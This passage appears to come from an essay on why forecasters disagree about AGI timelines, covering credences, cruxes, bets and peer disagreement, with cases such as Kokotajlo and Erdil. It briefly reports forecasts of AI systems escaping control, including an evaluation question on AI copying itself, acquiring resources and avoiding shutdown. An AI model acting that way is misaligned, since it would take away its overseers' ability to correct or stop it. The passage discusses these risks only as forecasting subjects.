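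- The number is false, and people who act on it make mistakes. This is Benson-Tilsen's complaint.
- Stating the number in public does harm, for example because the forecaster loses credibility when a year she named passes quietly. This can happen even if her number is right.
- The forecaster should hold a different number because it would have better effects.

### Which errors matter?

A false credence does no practical harm unless it changes what somebody does. Suppose a donor can fund a fast project or a slow one. The fast project does the same amount of good whether or not AGI arrives by 2030. The slow one does 1.5 times as much good if AGI has not arrived by then, and none if it has. She should fund the slow project if the chance of AGI by 2030 is less than one in three, and otherwise the fast one.

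| Credence the evidence supports | Donor's credence | Size of her error | Project she funds | Expected good she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 6.6 bits | Fast | 33% |
| 50% | 1% | 6.6 bits | Slow | 25% |
| 40% | 95% | 4.8 bits | Fast | None |
| 31% | 36% | 0.3 bits | Fast | 3% |

In the third row the donor is far too confident but still funds the right project. In the last row her credence is nearly right, but she funds the wrong project. This mistake does little harm, because the two projects are almost equally good when the probability is close to one in three. A credence is strategically poor in a way worth arguing about only if it leads someone to a much worse decision.

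*Enough about AI timelines* argues that a project is probably too finicky to work on if every little update to a forecast matters to it. But neither of the donor's projects is that sensitive to forecasts. She is close to the threshold only because she has two good options.

A credence can be badly wrong without changing someone's position on policy, as the dialogue shows. Benson-Tilsen and Demski started 7.2 bits apart, so at least one of them was badly wrong, yet both want everyone to stop AGI research. Benson-Tilsen considers even a 0.09 per cent chance of killing all humans an atrocious risk to take. Moving from 60 per cent to 1 per cent would have given Demski no reason to drop his support for a ban, but it could have changed his mind about which research to do in the meantime.

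### The charge works in both directions

Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 1 per cent chance will think that a donor who gives it 50 per cent is wasting a third of the good she could do. Someone at 50 per cent will think that a donor at 1 per cent is wasting a quarter. Each can truthfully say that the other's credence is strategically poor, so the accusation can't help settle which of them is right. It only shows that the disagreement is worth arguing about, and they still have to argue about the evidence.

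Benson-Tilsen's complaint is that a credence is false. Nobody can sincerely say that about their own current credence, because they would already have changed it. They can, however, think that their number is right and that publishing it would do harm, which is one reason to keep the two complaints separate.

People have also blamed late forecasts for misdirecting money. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invited readers to refute his view of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He believes that it had bad timelines, that it reached them by invalid reasoning, and that they controlled its funding. He also thinks it failed to keep what its funders and friends wanted to hear from influencing its beliefs. If he is right about that influence, Open Philanthropy let the effects of a belief shape the belief, perhaps without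 noticing.

### Why not choose the number with the best effects?

Some people might deliberately choose a credence for its effect on decisions. Suppose an adviser thinks AGI by 2030 has a 10 per cent chance. Her minister will prepare for it only if the chance is above 25 per cent, so she decides to adopt 40 per cent as her number.

The adviser must first judge whether it would be good for the minister to prepare, which depends on how likely AGI is, and for that she needs her original 10 per cent. So her credence is still 10 per cent, and the 40 per cent is only something she says. The minister doesn't know this and may use the 40 per cent in other decisions. He might cancel a ten-year research programme that was well worth funding at 10 per cent. If preparing makes sense at 10 per cent, the adviser really disagrees with the minister about his threshold of 25 per cent, and she should tell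 him why it is too high.

A policy can suit one purpose, but a belief has to serve every decision that depends on it, including decisions nobody has thought of yet. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen points out that his reasons for working on slow projects don't make early AGI any less likely. Someone who follows his advice can plan for 2045 while giving AGI by 2030 whatever probability they think the evidence supports.

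He also worries that people fail to separate "I think AGI comes soon" from a commitment to work together against the danger. In a group that confuses the two, a member who comes to expect AGI later, for good reasons, will seem to be losing interest in the cause. Some members will keep their stated probabilities high to show loyalty, and others will mistake those probabilities for evidence.

### Public numbers are also acts

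The best reply to these arguments is that publishing a probability is an act, and a forecaster is responsible for the consequences she can foresee. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that openness would lead others to conclude that AI was important to get involved with, but not that it was dangerous. Benson-Tilsen gave his own probabilities even though he thinks that doing so encourages people to copy one another and form shallow alliances, and hides the reasoning that would be more useful.

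Forecasters who decline to give a date can lead readers to infer one too. Yudkowsky has said that his answer to Ajeya Cotra's forecast was essentially that neither of them knew when AGI would come. A commenter pointed out that he had attacked dates around 2050 much more often than very early ones, and had made a bet about 2030. Readers could infer that he expected AI capable of destroying humanity by about 2028 to 2030, whether or not he meant them to.

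This reply is right about statements, but it gives nobody a reason to change a belief. The hosts of the 2018 talk decided who should hear their views without having to lower their own probabilities. A forecaster can also choose whether to publish, which audience to address, and whether to emphasise her median or the chance of a very early date. But if she invents a number, her listeners can't use it to make their own decisions, and once they find out, they will trust her next number less.

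The argument is harder when a forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. Suppose AGI by 2030 has a 10 per cent chance if a famous forecaster stays silent. For every ten percentage points in the probability she announces, excited investors raise the chance by one point. If she announces 60 per cent, the true chance becomes 16. For her announcement x to be accurate, it must satisfy

x = 10 + 0.1x,

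so she should say 11.1 per cent if she says anything. Here the effects of her statement do belong in her credence, but only because they change how likely AGI is. Whether she likes those effects is a reason to speak or stay silent. It has no bearing on which number is accurate.

### The title of *AI 2027*

The dispute over the title of *AI 2027* was about public effects of this kind. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wrote it because they didn't think any good scenarios followed events all the way through. To write one, they had to put dates on the events.

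According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly produces better AI, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 when it ended. His co-authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. They kept 2027 as the scenario's date because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The announcement suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

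Yudkowsky later wrote that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, at the expense of people who were being more cooperative. He hadn't objected at the time because he didn't expect objecting to make any difference. Kokotajlo was surprised, since the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on. He said they would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained. When the team voted on names, Kokotajlo's favourites were "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thinks only the last would have been better. Another commenter objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like.

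The authors also defended the choice of year. One said *AI 2027* was obviously not a confident prediction and the website clearly said so. Elsewhere, a reader found it disingenuous to use the most likely year instead of the median. A co-author answered that the most likely year is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about using it. He conceded that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's.

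Another participant in that discussion gave a better reason for the early date. If you write out a project step by step, the steps might add up to four months even though you expect the project to take six, because you allow two months for delays, some of which you can't identify in advance. Similarly, scenario writers can describe the delays they foresee but can't easily describe the ones they don't, so a step-by-step scenario will tend to finish before their median.

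This justifies the dates in the story better than the one in the title. Suppose the authors gave the events a 20 per cent chance of happening that fast. If they don't happen in that time, the logarithmic penalty is 0.3 bits. A reader who knows only the title may think the authors gave a 90 per cent chance, and will judge them as if the penalty were 3.3 bits. The authors could foresee this, since they said the year would probably pass without the events. But almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and some might never have opened a scenario with a vaguer title. One commenter thought that people who expect AGI so soon should say so loudly, both to create urgency and so that others can correct them if it doesn't happen.

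A reader who thought the dates in "AI 2027" were too early still didn't think the title mattered much. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody regards it as a normal technology, nobody will criticize the choice of year. If it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. This is plausible for people who follow AI closely and can see that events have run only somewhat behind the scenario, but less plausible for people who remember only the year.

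By early 2026, news reports about AI Futures Project's new forecasts already contained substantial errors, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group's website had displayed dates based on Lifland's assumptions by default, with a note saying so. To reduce confusion, the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions, which did not require either man to change his forecast. The group has since published another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites that scenario as one reason the update was late.

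## How can people with very different numbers find where they disagree?

When two people each think the other's credence is strategically poor, they still have to find out why their numbers differ. They can do this in six steps:

1. Agree on the event and the date.
2. Compare whole timeline distributions as well as the figures for 2030.
3. Look for a crux, a claim on which somebody's number depends, and split each probability by it.
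4. State each other's case until the other person accepts the summary.
5. Name observations that would move each number, and say how far.
6. Bet on those observations where possible.

People who skip the first step may argue at length about whether AI is creative before discovering that one of them was forecasting a superhuman programmer. Comparing probability distributions over arrival dates helps people decide what kind of crux to look for. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2030 a 40 per cent chance and another gives it 5 per cent. If both give it about 70 per cent by 2040, they probably agree on what AGI requires and disagree about the pace. If they instead give it 45 and 10 per cent, they probably disagree about whether the current approach works at all.

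### Splitting a probability by a crux

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at 1 per cent and a believer puts it at 60 per cent. They suspect that their crux is whether current methods suffice, meaning that bigger and better-trained versions of existing systems could reach AGI without new fundamental ideas. Each writes down three numbers that together determine their overall probability.

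| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 5% | 70% |
| AGI by 2030 if they do | 15% | 80% |
| AGI by 2030 if they don't | 0.25% | 13% |
| AGI by 2030 overall | 1% | 60% |

The sceptic's total is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.25%, and the believer's is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 13%. They should write down the parts before calculating the total, or they will be tempted to choose parts that produce the number they have already announced.

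Now suppose the sceptic accepts some of the believer's numbers and keeps the rest of her own.

| Believer's numbers she accepts | Her new credence | Equivalent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% that current methods suffice | 11% | 3.6 bits |
| 80% for AGI by 2030 if they do | 4% | 2.1 bits |
| Both of these | 56% | 7.0 bits |
| 13% for AGI by 2030 if they don't | 13% | 3.9 bits |
| All three | 60% | 7.2 bits |

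If the believer convinces her that current methods probably suffice, she reaches only 11 per cent, because she still expects them to take a long time. If he instead convinces her that they would work quickly, if at all, she reaches 4 per cent, because she still doubts that they suffice. He has to convince her of both to bring her close to his own number.

The sceptic and the believer could easily argue about current methods for weeks without discussing the case in which those methods don't suffice. The sceptic considers that case 95 per cent likely, so her total depends heavily on how soon people might find the missing ideas. Accepting the believer's 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 in that case would move her total further than accepting either of his other numbers alone.

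If the believer adopted the sceptic's 5 per cent probability that current methods suffice, his total would also fall sharply, from 60 to 16 per cent. A claim that matters this much to both sides is called a double crux. But even a definite answer would leave these two far apart. If they learned that current methods suffice, she would say 15 per cent and he would say 80, a gap of 4.5 bits. If they learned the opposite, she would say 0.25 per cent and he would say 13, a gap of 5.9 bits. They started 7.2 bits apart, so most of that gap would remain either way. They therefore need to split their estimates again, for instance by whether AI will soon speed up AI research.

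A claim can also be too close to the conclusion to be useful. In the 2025 dialogue, Demski asked why progress towards AGI should differ so much from visible AI progress, and remarked that this question seemed equivalent to the whole debate. If two people split their probabilities by such a claim, it will explain the entire gap between them but won't help them decide what to discuss.

### Unstated premises

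Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Demski didn't follow a procedure like this, and they never quite settled which event they meant. Demski used "AGI" for the fairly general AI that already existed and "ASI" for the dangerous kind that could do almost anything better than people. Benson-Tilsen called this very stupid, since half of their argument was about whether existing systems were generally intelligent at all. Demski read Benson-Tilsen's premises about general intelligence as premises about ASI when he answered them, and admitted that this translation wasn't totally safe.

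Benson-Tilsen's opening complaint was about a missing premise. People who expect AGI soon, he wrote, observe that AI keeps learning to do new tasks and infer that it will soon do truly creative work. He had often asked them what justified the inference, with little success, so he offered three possible answers himself:

- AI has been getting more creative, and this trend will continue.
- AI isn't very creative, but it doesn't need to be in order to help human researchers build creative AI within a couple of years.
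- AI is already fully creative.

Demski accepted versions of the first two. He thought current models were slightly creative and would improve. He also thought an intelligence explosion within five years would depend mainly on programming and carrying out long tasks, which AI companies were focusing on.

The two answers need different evidence, and Benson-Tilsen asked Demski to choose one or both to argue for. Demski continued to draw on both, but in his closing remarks he recognised that, depending on what "creative" means, AI with no creativity might be unable to produce the wave of AI-assisted innovation he expected. His second answer might therefore rely on his first.

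### "What do you think you see?"

Partway through, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he despaired of bridging the gap. He could follow many of Demski's remarks individually but couldn't see how they led to 60 per cent in five years. "What do you think you see???" he asked.

Demski thought this question did little more than express disbelief. He imagined Alice and Bob squinting at a distant object that Alice thinks is a truck and Bob thinks is a grain silo. If Alice asks Bob what he thinks he sees, he can only repeat his answer. She would learn more by asking where the top of the silo is, or by pointing out what she takes to be wheels. Demski suggested that they name cruxes instead.

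Demski considered the question unproductive but tried to answer it anyway. He saw a long trend of accelerating progress, computers that people can talk to, a field that had moved beyond systems built for one purpose, and a large share of human effort going into further progress. He expected this answer to cause more frustration, but Benson-Tilsen found it easier to work with than the earlier arguments. He could pick one of its few broad claims, ask for slightly more detail, pick a part of that, and continue until he reached a crux. Benson-Tilsen chose the claim about moving beyond narrow systems, because he doubted that doing many tasks well shows general intelligence. Demski's short answer was a better starting point than several pages of argument, and they might have saved time by exchanging such summaries at the beginning.

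### Stating the other person's case

Benson-Tilsen also admitted that he couldn't pass Demski's ideological Turing test ("ITT"). The economist Bryan Caplan coined the term for stating an opposing view so well that its supporters would take you for one of them. In a discussion between two people, you pass if the other person accepts your version of their view.

Demski didn't pass either. He described Benson-Tilsen as believing that language models have only crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill, and no fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work things out in unfamiliar situations. Demski himself thought they were mostly crystallised and slightly fluid. Benson-Tilsen questioned the description and put the fluid part at tiny but above zero. Their apparent difference of principle was therefore one of degree, between "tiny" and "slight", and they still had to discuss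 how quickly the fluid part might grow.

Another misunderstanding came up when Benson-Tilsen asked why Demski's hazard rate fell so sharply after 2030. He couldn't see why AGI should need either another round or two of scaling or several decades, with nothing in between.

Demski had an AI model rewrite his reasoning for an eight-year-old, as a story about a rocket running short of fuel. He thought AGI could need any amount of scaling, and that only the money would run out suddenly. Benson-Tilsen had mistaken this claim about investment for one about algorithms. Asking about the years after 2030 revealed the misunderstanding, which their long discussion of the years before 2030 had not.

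### A shared crux that they couldn't test

The dialogue produced a double crux. Benson-Tilsen said it would matter a great deal to him if the core algorithms of intelligence were present "well enough" in the training data. Demski agreed that his view required this, and that it also required near-future AI systems to be able to learn those algorithms from that data.

Benson-Tilsen doubted it because people rarely write down how they think. Mathematicians, for example, publish a tidy proof and leave out the false starts that led to it. Demski agreed that text reveals little about how its author thinks, but he didn't expect this problem to take decades to overcome.

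Demski and Benson-Tilsen couldn't agree on a test. Demski proposed a benchmark of analogies. Benson-Tilsen replied that benchmarks consist of short, similar tasks with clear answers, so they would miss the ability he had in mind. When Demski asked why he believed that AI lacked this ability, Benson-Tilsen cited many occasions when he had watched himself or other people think hard and creatively. He wanted Demski to recall similar occasions and ask what made that thinking work. Such evidence may be good for the person who has it, but it is very hard to pass on.

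They also disagreed about evidence they both had. In one experiment, researchers trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and the models could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski considered this slightly creative, but Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached a name to ideas they already had. By the end, both suspected that they meant different things by "creative".

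### What changed Demski's number

A few weeks later, Demski finished Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay and read another sceptical forecast. He then tried to describe the next few years step by step, starting with changes he thought even Benson-Tilsen would accept: models would handle more complicated scenes and problems, use software tools better, and keep track of longer texts.

Next he counted how often AI companies had changed their methods in an important way. They had added training on human feedback in late 2022 and training on checkable problems in late 2024, so such changes seemed to happen about once every two years. At that rate, there would be only one or two more before AI became good enough to speed up research substantially. An intelligence explosion before 2030 would require either that those changes be enough or that scaling be enough before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't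 sure this was plausible, and said he had gone from 50 per cent to something like 30.

Demski had also given 60 per cent during the debate, and his numbers did not always refer to the same event. If he started from 50 per cent, he moved by 1.2 bits instead of 1.8. Either way, he changed his mind while writing out his own scenario and did not attribute the change to any one of Benson-Tilsen's objections.

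Benson-Tilsen found 30 per cent almost as puzzling as 60. He thought such a number required both that researchers were already close to AGI and that AI companies were making the relevant kind of progress, and he said he couldn't state a convincing case for either. He announced no change in his own number, but he learned from the dialogue which two claims he wanted Demski to defend.

Kokotajlo had a similar experience with the method. In his 2023 discussion with Cotra and Erdil, he wrote a scenario to see how the others would react to particular developments. He and others have since run versions of the exercise several times. Participants told him that making themselves write out their median scenario was more valuable than the discussion that followed.

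### Observations that would change a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers and the others gave none. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that their forecasts of distant AGI didn't rest on any detailed model.

One writer thought he was being unfair to them. It takes time to search for the least impressive example, anyone who gives one risks looking foolish, and a person can reasonably expect AI to master many more tasks without getting close to AGI. The last defence is legitimate, but a forecaster who wouldn't bring her date forward when AI succeeds at a task can't push it back when AI fails at it.

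Wyeth did better than the panel by naming a condition in advance, that AI would succeed at realistic software tasks longer than 8 to 16 hours. But he didn't say whose tasks would count or how often AI had to succeed, so we can't tell from AI's success on METR's tests and its failures inside OpenAI whether his probability should now be 75 per cent. If he had written "a 50 per cent time horizon above 16 hours on METR's tests", he would have had to change his probability.

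A condition also needs a date after which failure counts. Wyeth had pointed out that language models were terrible at running a vending-machine business and slow at playing Pokémon. Demski replied that companies probably hadn't trained them on such tasks yet, and said he would be wrong if they had. Another commenter said that the relevant kind of training had only begun to work in late 2024. He expected the models of 2026 to give the first reasonable idea of its limits, and those limits to be clear by 2027. Someone who accepts this schedule should take failures in 2027 seriously, even though the failures of 2025 weren't strong evidence.

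In 2023, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario with six stages. In the fourth, set in the third quarter of 2025, millions of people treat AI as a colleague and an assistant, and it writes a lot of code. If the world reached that stage, Kokotajlo would give about a 90 per cent chance of AGI within roughly two and a half years, Cotra 75 per cent and Erdil 30 per cent.

Kokotajlo later judged that the world had roughly reached that stage, a few months late. Because all three had given numbers in 2023, one reader could reply that they still seemed to be below them. He wondered whether the stage had really arrived, since AI was much more useful to programmers than to anybody else, and noted that other evidence could have lowered their numbers. All three may also have misjudged how they would react.

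The same observation can matter to one person and hardly at all to another. Cotra had expected that by the end of 2024, AI would book flights and do simple shopping reliably enough for her to use it. It didn't, and she took this as a reason for later dates. Kokotajlo gave it almost no weight, because he expected popular assistants to appear only a year or two before superintelligence. AI had also improved on tests almost twice as fast as Cotra expected, and she said that if the assistants had arrived as well, her timelines would have matched his. The assistants were a crux for her but not for him, so arguing about them might never have changed his mind.

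### Bets

People who bet have to agree on wording, and whoever is wrong loses money. Bets on steps before AGI also pay out while money still has its ordinary value.

Such bets are less common than arguments. Wyeth said he had offered the *AI 2027* team a cash bet on the length of software tasks AI could complete, and that nobody accepted.

Kokotajlo and Erdil once devised a bet with no money at stake. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, but he has many ideas for machine learning experiments. The bet was about when AI assistants would let him carry out most of them without human engineers. He thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. If it happened within four, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view of timelines. Otherwise, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

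We can estimate how much the result should change their views. If "probably" means at least 50 per cent, Kokotajlo gave the event at least a 50 per cent chance within four years. Erdil gave it at most 50 per cent within 15 years, which at a constant yearly rate means at most 17 per cent within four. Success would favour Kokotajlo by at least 3 to 1, and failure would favour Erdil by at least 1.7 to 1. Either result would be useful evidence about which of them understands AI progress better. It would be weaker evidence about AGI, because Erdil could accept that AI can replace an engineer on small experiments and still think that full automation is far off.

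### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

The two men met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on far more than he had expected. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent.

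Kokotajlo had come to expect faster progress. Earlier in the year, his median for AI that matches top experts was 2030. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him as saying that the intelligence explosion seemed set for 2027 "after all", and that he was scared, sad and angry. On the podcast, he said that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029.

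Erdil immediately identified the crux as the software-only singularity, the idea that AI can keep rapidly improving itself with a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. This feedback loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before fizzling out, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify a high probability, and gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next three years.

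Even here, the event and the date shifted a little. Patel described the disagreement as about AI that is better than any expert "before 2029", but Erdil was talking about a particular feedback loop by late 2029. If we take Kokotajlo's number as 50 per cent, the gap is 2 bits with Erdil at 20 per cent and 3.2 bits with him at 10 per cent. Both gaps are far smaller than the 7.2 bits that first separated Benson-Tilsen and Demski.

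Splitting the forecast again would show more precisely where they disagree. For this kind of explosion to happen, companies must automate AI research, and progress must then accelerate greatly. Suppose both men put the chance of automation by late 2029 at 80 per cent. Kokotajlo would then have to put the chance of a great acceleration afterwards at more than 62 per cent, and Erdil could put it at 25 per cent at most. In that case, they would need to discuss how much faster progress gets once AI does the research. If Erdil doubts that companies will automate research by late 2029, they should discuss current AI agents instead.

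Evidence about that acceleration is hard to obtain. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that METR's report on Anthropic, with its redacted data, "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. People who have correctly identified their crux may therefore still be unable to settle it, because a company holds information that would help.

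Kokotajlo also had to correct a summary of his view, and anyone arguing against that summary would have been disputing a claim he didn't make. Patel introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't believe this. He claimed that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals.

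Both men thought that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either number called for a serious plan, which the world doesn't have. They also agreed that if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty, antagonising China now is a mistake. These conclusions hold whether the probability is 20 or 50 per cent.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo wants the companies to slow down. They also disagreed about how AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether it is reassuring that current systems mostly seem nice. Their disagreement about how AI would treat people may affect their policies more than their timelines do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion at 50 per cent and the chance of losing control after one at 70 per cent, while Erdil puts them at 20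 and 10 per cent. The chance of both happening is then 35 per cent for Kokotajlo and 2 per cent for Erdil. If Erdil adopted only Kokotajlo's timelines, his total would rise to just 5 per cent. If he adopted only Kokotajlo's view of what follows an explosion, it would rise to 14 per cent.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, according to Patel. For the same year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Checking Erdil's predictions won't do much to show who is right, because someone who expects superintelligence should also expect AI to win at video games. Superintelligence in 2027 would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view, while its absence would be modest evidence for Erdil's.

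In 2023, Erdil's median for automating nearly all remote work was 40 years away. In 2025, the first part of his conversation with Patel was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". His median for full automation is now 2040. He attributed an earlier change to AI companies' revenue growing faster than he expected. Argument helped him and Kokotajlo identify what they disagreed about, but new evidence seems to have done more to bring their forecasts closer together.

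### What happens when groups try

The Forecasting Research Institute tested structured argument on a larger scale in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), though the subject was AI catastrophe, not the date of AGI. Half of the 22 participants were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent about two months of 2023 reading, debating and looking for good cruxes, which were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100.

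The worried group's median forecast was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, a gap of 7.7 bits in log odds. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the outcome of one such question would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

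This result is less surprising after the invented example, in which a definite answer about current methods still left the sceptic and the believer far apart. The two groups in the study expected fairly similar things of AI before 2030, and much of their disagreement was about what would happen later. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would do severe damage in that time, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Many of the sceptics seem to have thought the danger was real but would develop slowly.

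Kokotajlo has also had a long public disagreement with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought Kokotajlo and Narayanan together to look for common ground. In Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that an intelligence explosion is approaching fast, and Narayanan replied that AI is powerful but controllable. Bankless described the crux as "capability vs. power", roughly whether AI that can do more will also gain more control over the world.

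Later in 2025, authors from both camps published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that strong AGI may not arrive this decade and that AI will remain a normal technology until it does. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which both sides thought would be bad.

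The two camps therefore agreed on much of what would follow with strong AGI and without it, but left open how likely it was to come soon. The invented sceptic and believer, by contrast, disagreed even about what would follow if current methods sufficed. Both kinds of disagreement can produce the same gap in the final probability, but the two camps behind the joint statement can support many of the same policies without closing theirs.

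The joint statement also predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks and might still fail at mundane tasks that people do easily. Both sides expected the high scores, so those scores don't favor either view. The two sides will learn more about who is right from how quickly AI stops failing at the mundane tasks.

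## How far should other people's numbers move one's own?

Two people can work out exactly where they disagree and still not convince each other. Kokotajlo and Erdil identified their crux almost immediately but still finished at least two bits apart. Each now knows that a well-informed person has heard his reasons and isn't persuaded, and perhaps that alone should change his number.

Toby Ord thinks it should, at least for anyone who is sure of a narrow range of years. His argument for broad timelines has four steps:

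- Informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will come, and they still disagree after years of updating on new evidence.
- They come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge everything they know.
- When you disagree with someone who is as good a judge as you are, she sees things more clearly about half the time.
- A narrow distribution gives almost no chance to her being right, so yours should be broad.

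The disagreement is real, but part of it comes from people forecasting different events. The "half the time" claim holds for anyone who is an equally good judge, so the argument depends on whether the people who disagree with you are, and on what "broad" implies for 2030.

### Why honest forecasters don't simply converge

Under ideal conditions, two people couldn't go on disagreeing. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. He proved that if their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can achieve this by telling each other their numbers.

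Aumann illustrates the result with a coin that may be biased. Both people start out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, in which case someone who has seen h heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

Each person tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and says 2/3, and the other gets tails and says 1/3. Each can infer the other's result from their number, so both move to 1/2.

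You learn less from someone's probability when you don't know how much evidence is behind it. Suppose you and a friend toss the same coin separately, each starting with a uniform prior over its bias. You see three heads in four tosses, so your probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Your friend says 1/3, which could come from a single toss that landed tails or from one head in four tosses. You should move to 57 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Aumann's theorem implies that the two of you will still end up agreeing if you keep telling each other your revised probabilities.

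Benson-Tilsen and Demski exchanged numbers and reasons for weeks and remained more than five bits apart, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must fail for them. They may have started with different probabilities, since even one rule of thumb gave anything from 7 to 85 per cent for AGI by 2030, depending on what the forecaster counted. Aumann thought that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if they simply started with different probabilities.

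The theorem also requires each person to believe that the other responds correctly to evidence. Aumann noted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Benson-Tilsen suspects such a bias in people who expect AGI soon, because he thinks they have failed to lower their opinion of what fluent conversation shows. The two numbers also have to concern the same event, and Demski's didn't always do so. The theorem therefore doesn't oblige either man to change his number. But if they share a starting point and trust each other's reasoning, they can't explain the remaining gap by saying they have seen different evidence.

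### Equal weight, and who counts as a peer

Philosophers have argued about a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it but reach opposite conclusions. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that you should give the other person's conclusion the same weight as your own. If you both watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won, you should consider yourselves equally likely to be right.

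He argues that favouring yourself would let you prove your own superiority without evidence. If you were 70 per cent sure of being right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you had been right about 70 times and were clearly the better judge, without having checked a single result. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues more generally that we all respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence, and that a rational person makes allowance for this. Christensen concludes that when other competent people disagree with us, we often need to be much less confident.

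Giving equal weight to a peer's view still lets you find some answers less credible than others. If you work out that each diner owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can reasonably think she made the mistake. Elga accepts this, because you would have said beforehand that an answer you found absurd was probably wrong. But if your friend finds your answer just as absurd, and each of you has been wrong in half of such cases in the past, both answers get equal weight again. Benson-Tilsen and Demski seem closer to this symmetrical case. Each found the other's number hard to understand, so neither can treat his own puzzlement as evidence that the other is wrong.

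Elga's definition of a peer is demanding. You count someone as a peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she can consider Beth clever, honest and well informed and still not count her as a peer about abortion.

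Similarly, people who disagree about AGI by 2030 tend to disagree about whether AI is creative, how much test scores show, and how many new ideas AGI still requires. On Elga's view, they should defer most to people who already agree with them on such matters. If they follow this advice strictly, believers and sceptics will each mostly consult their own side, and Ord's argument will not apply.

The two camps can still compare how well each has forecast test scores, company revenue and employment without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Neither camp's record is good enough to justify dismissing the other, but the records don't support exactly equal weight either, because skill at short-range questions may not carry over to AGI. A person who gives the whole opposing camp a 1 per cent chance of seeing the matter more clearly needs a better reason than its disagreement with her on related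 questions. Ord's "half the time" is too strong for many real disagreements, but his argument only requires that the chance not be tiny.

### Kelly's objection that the evidence still counts

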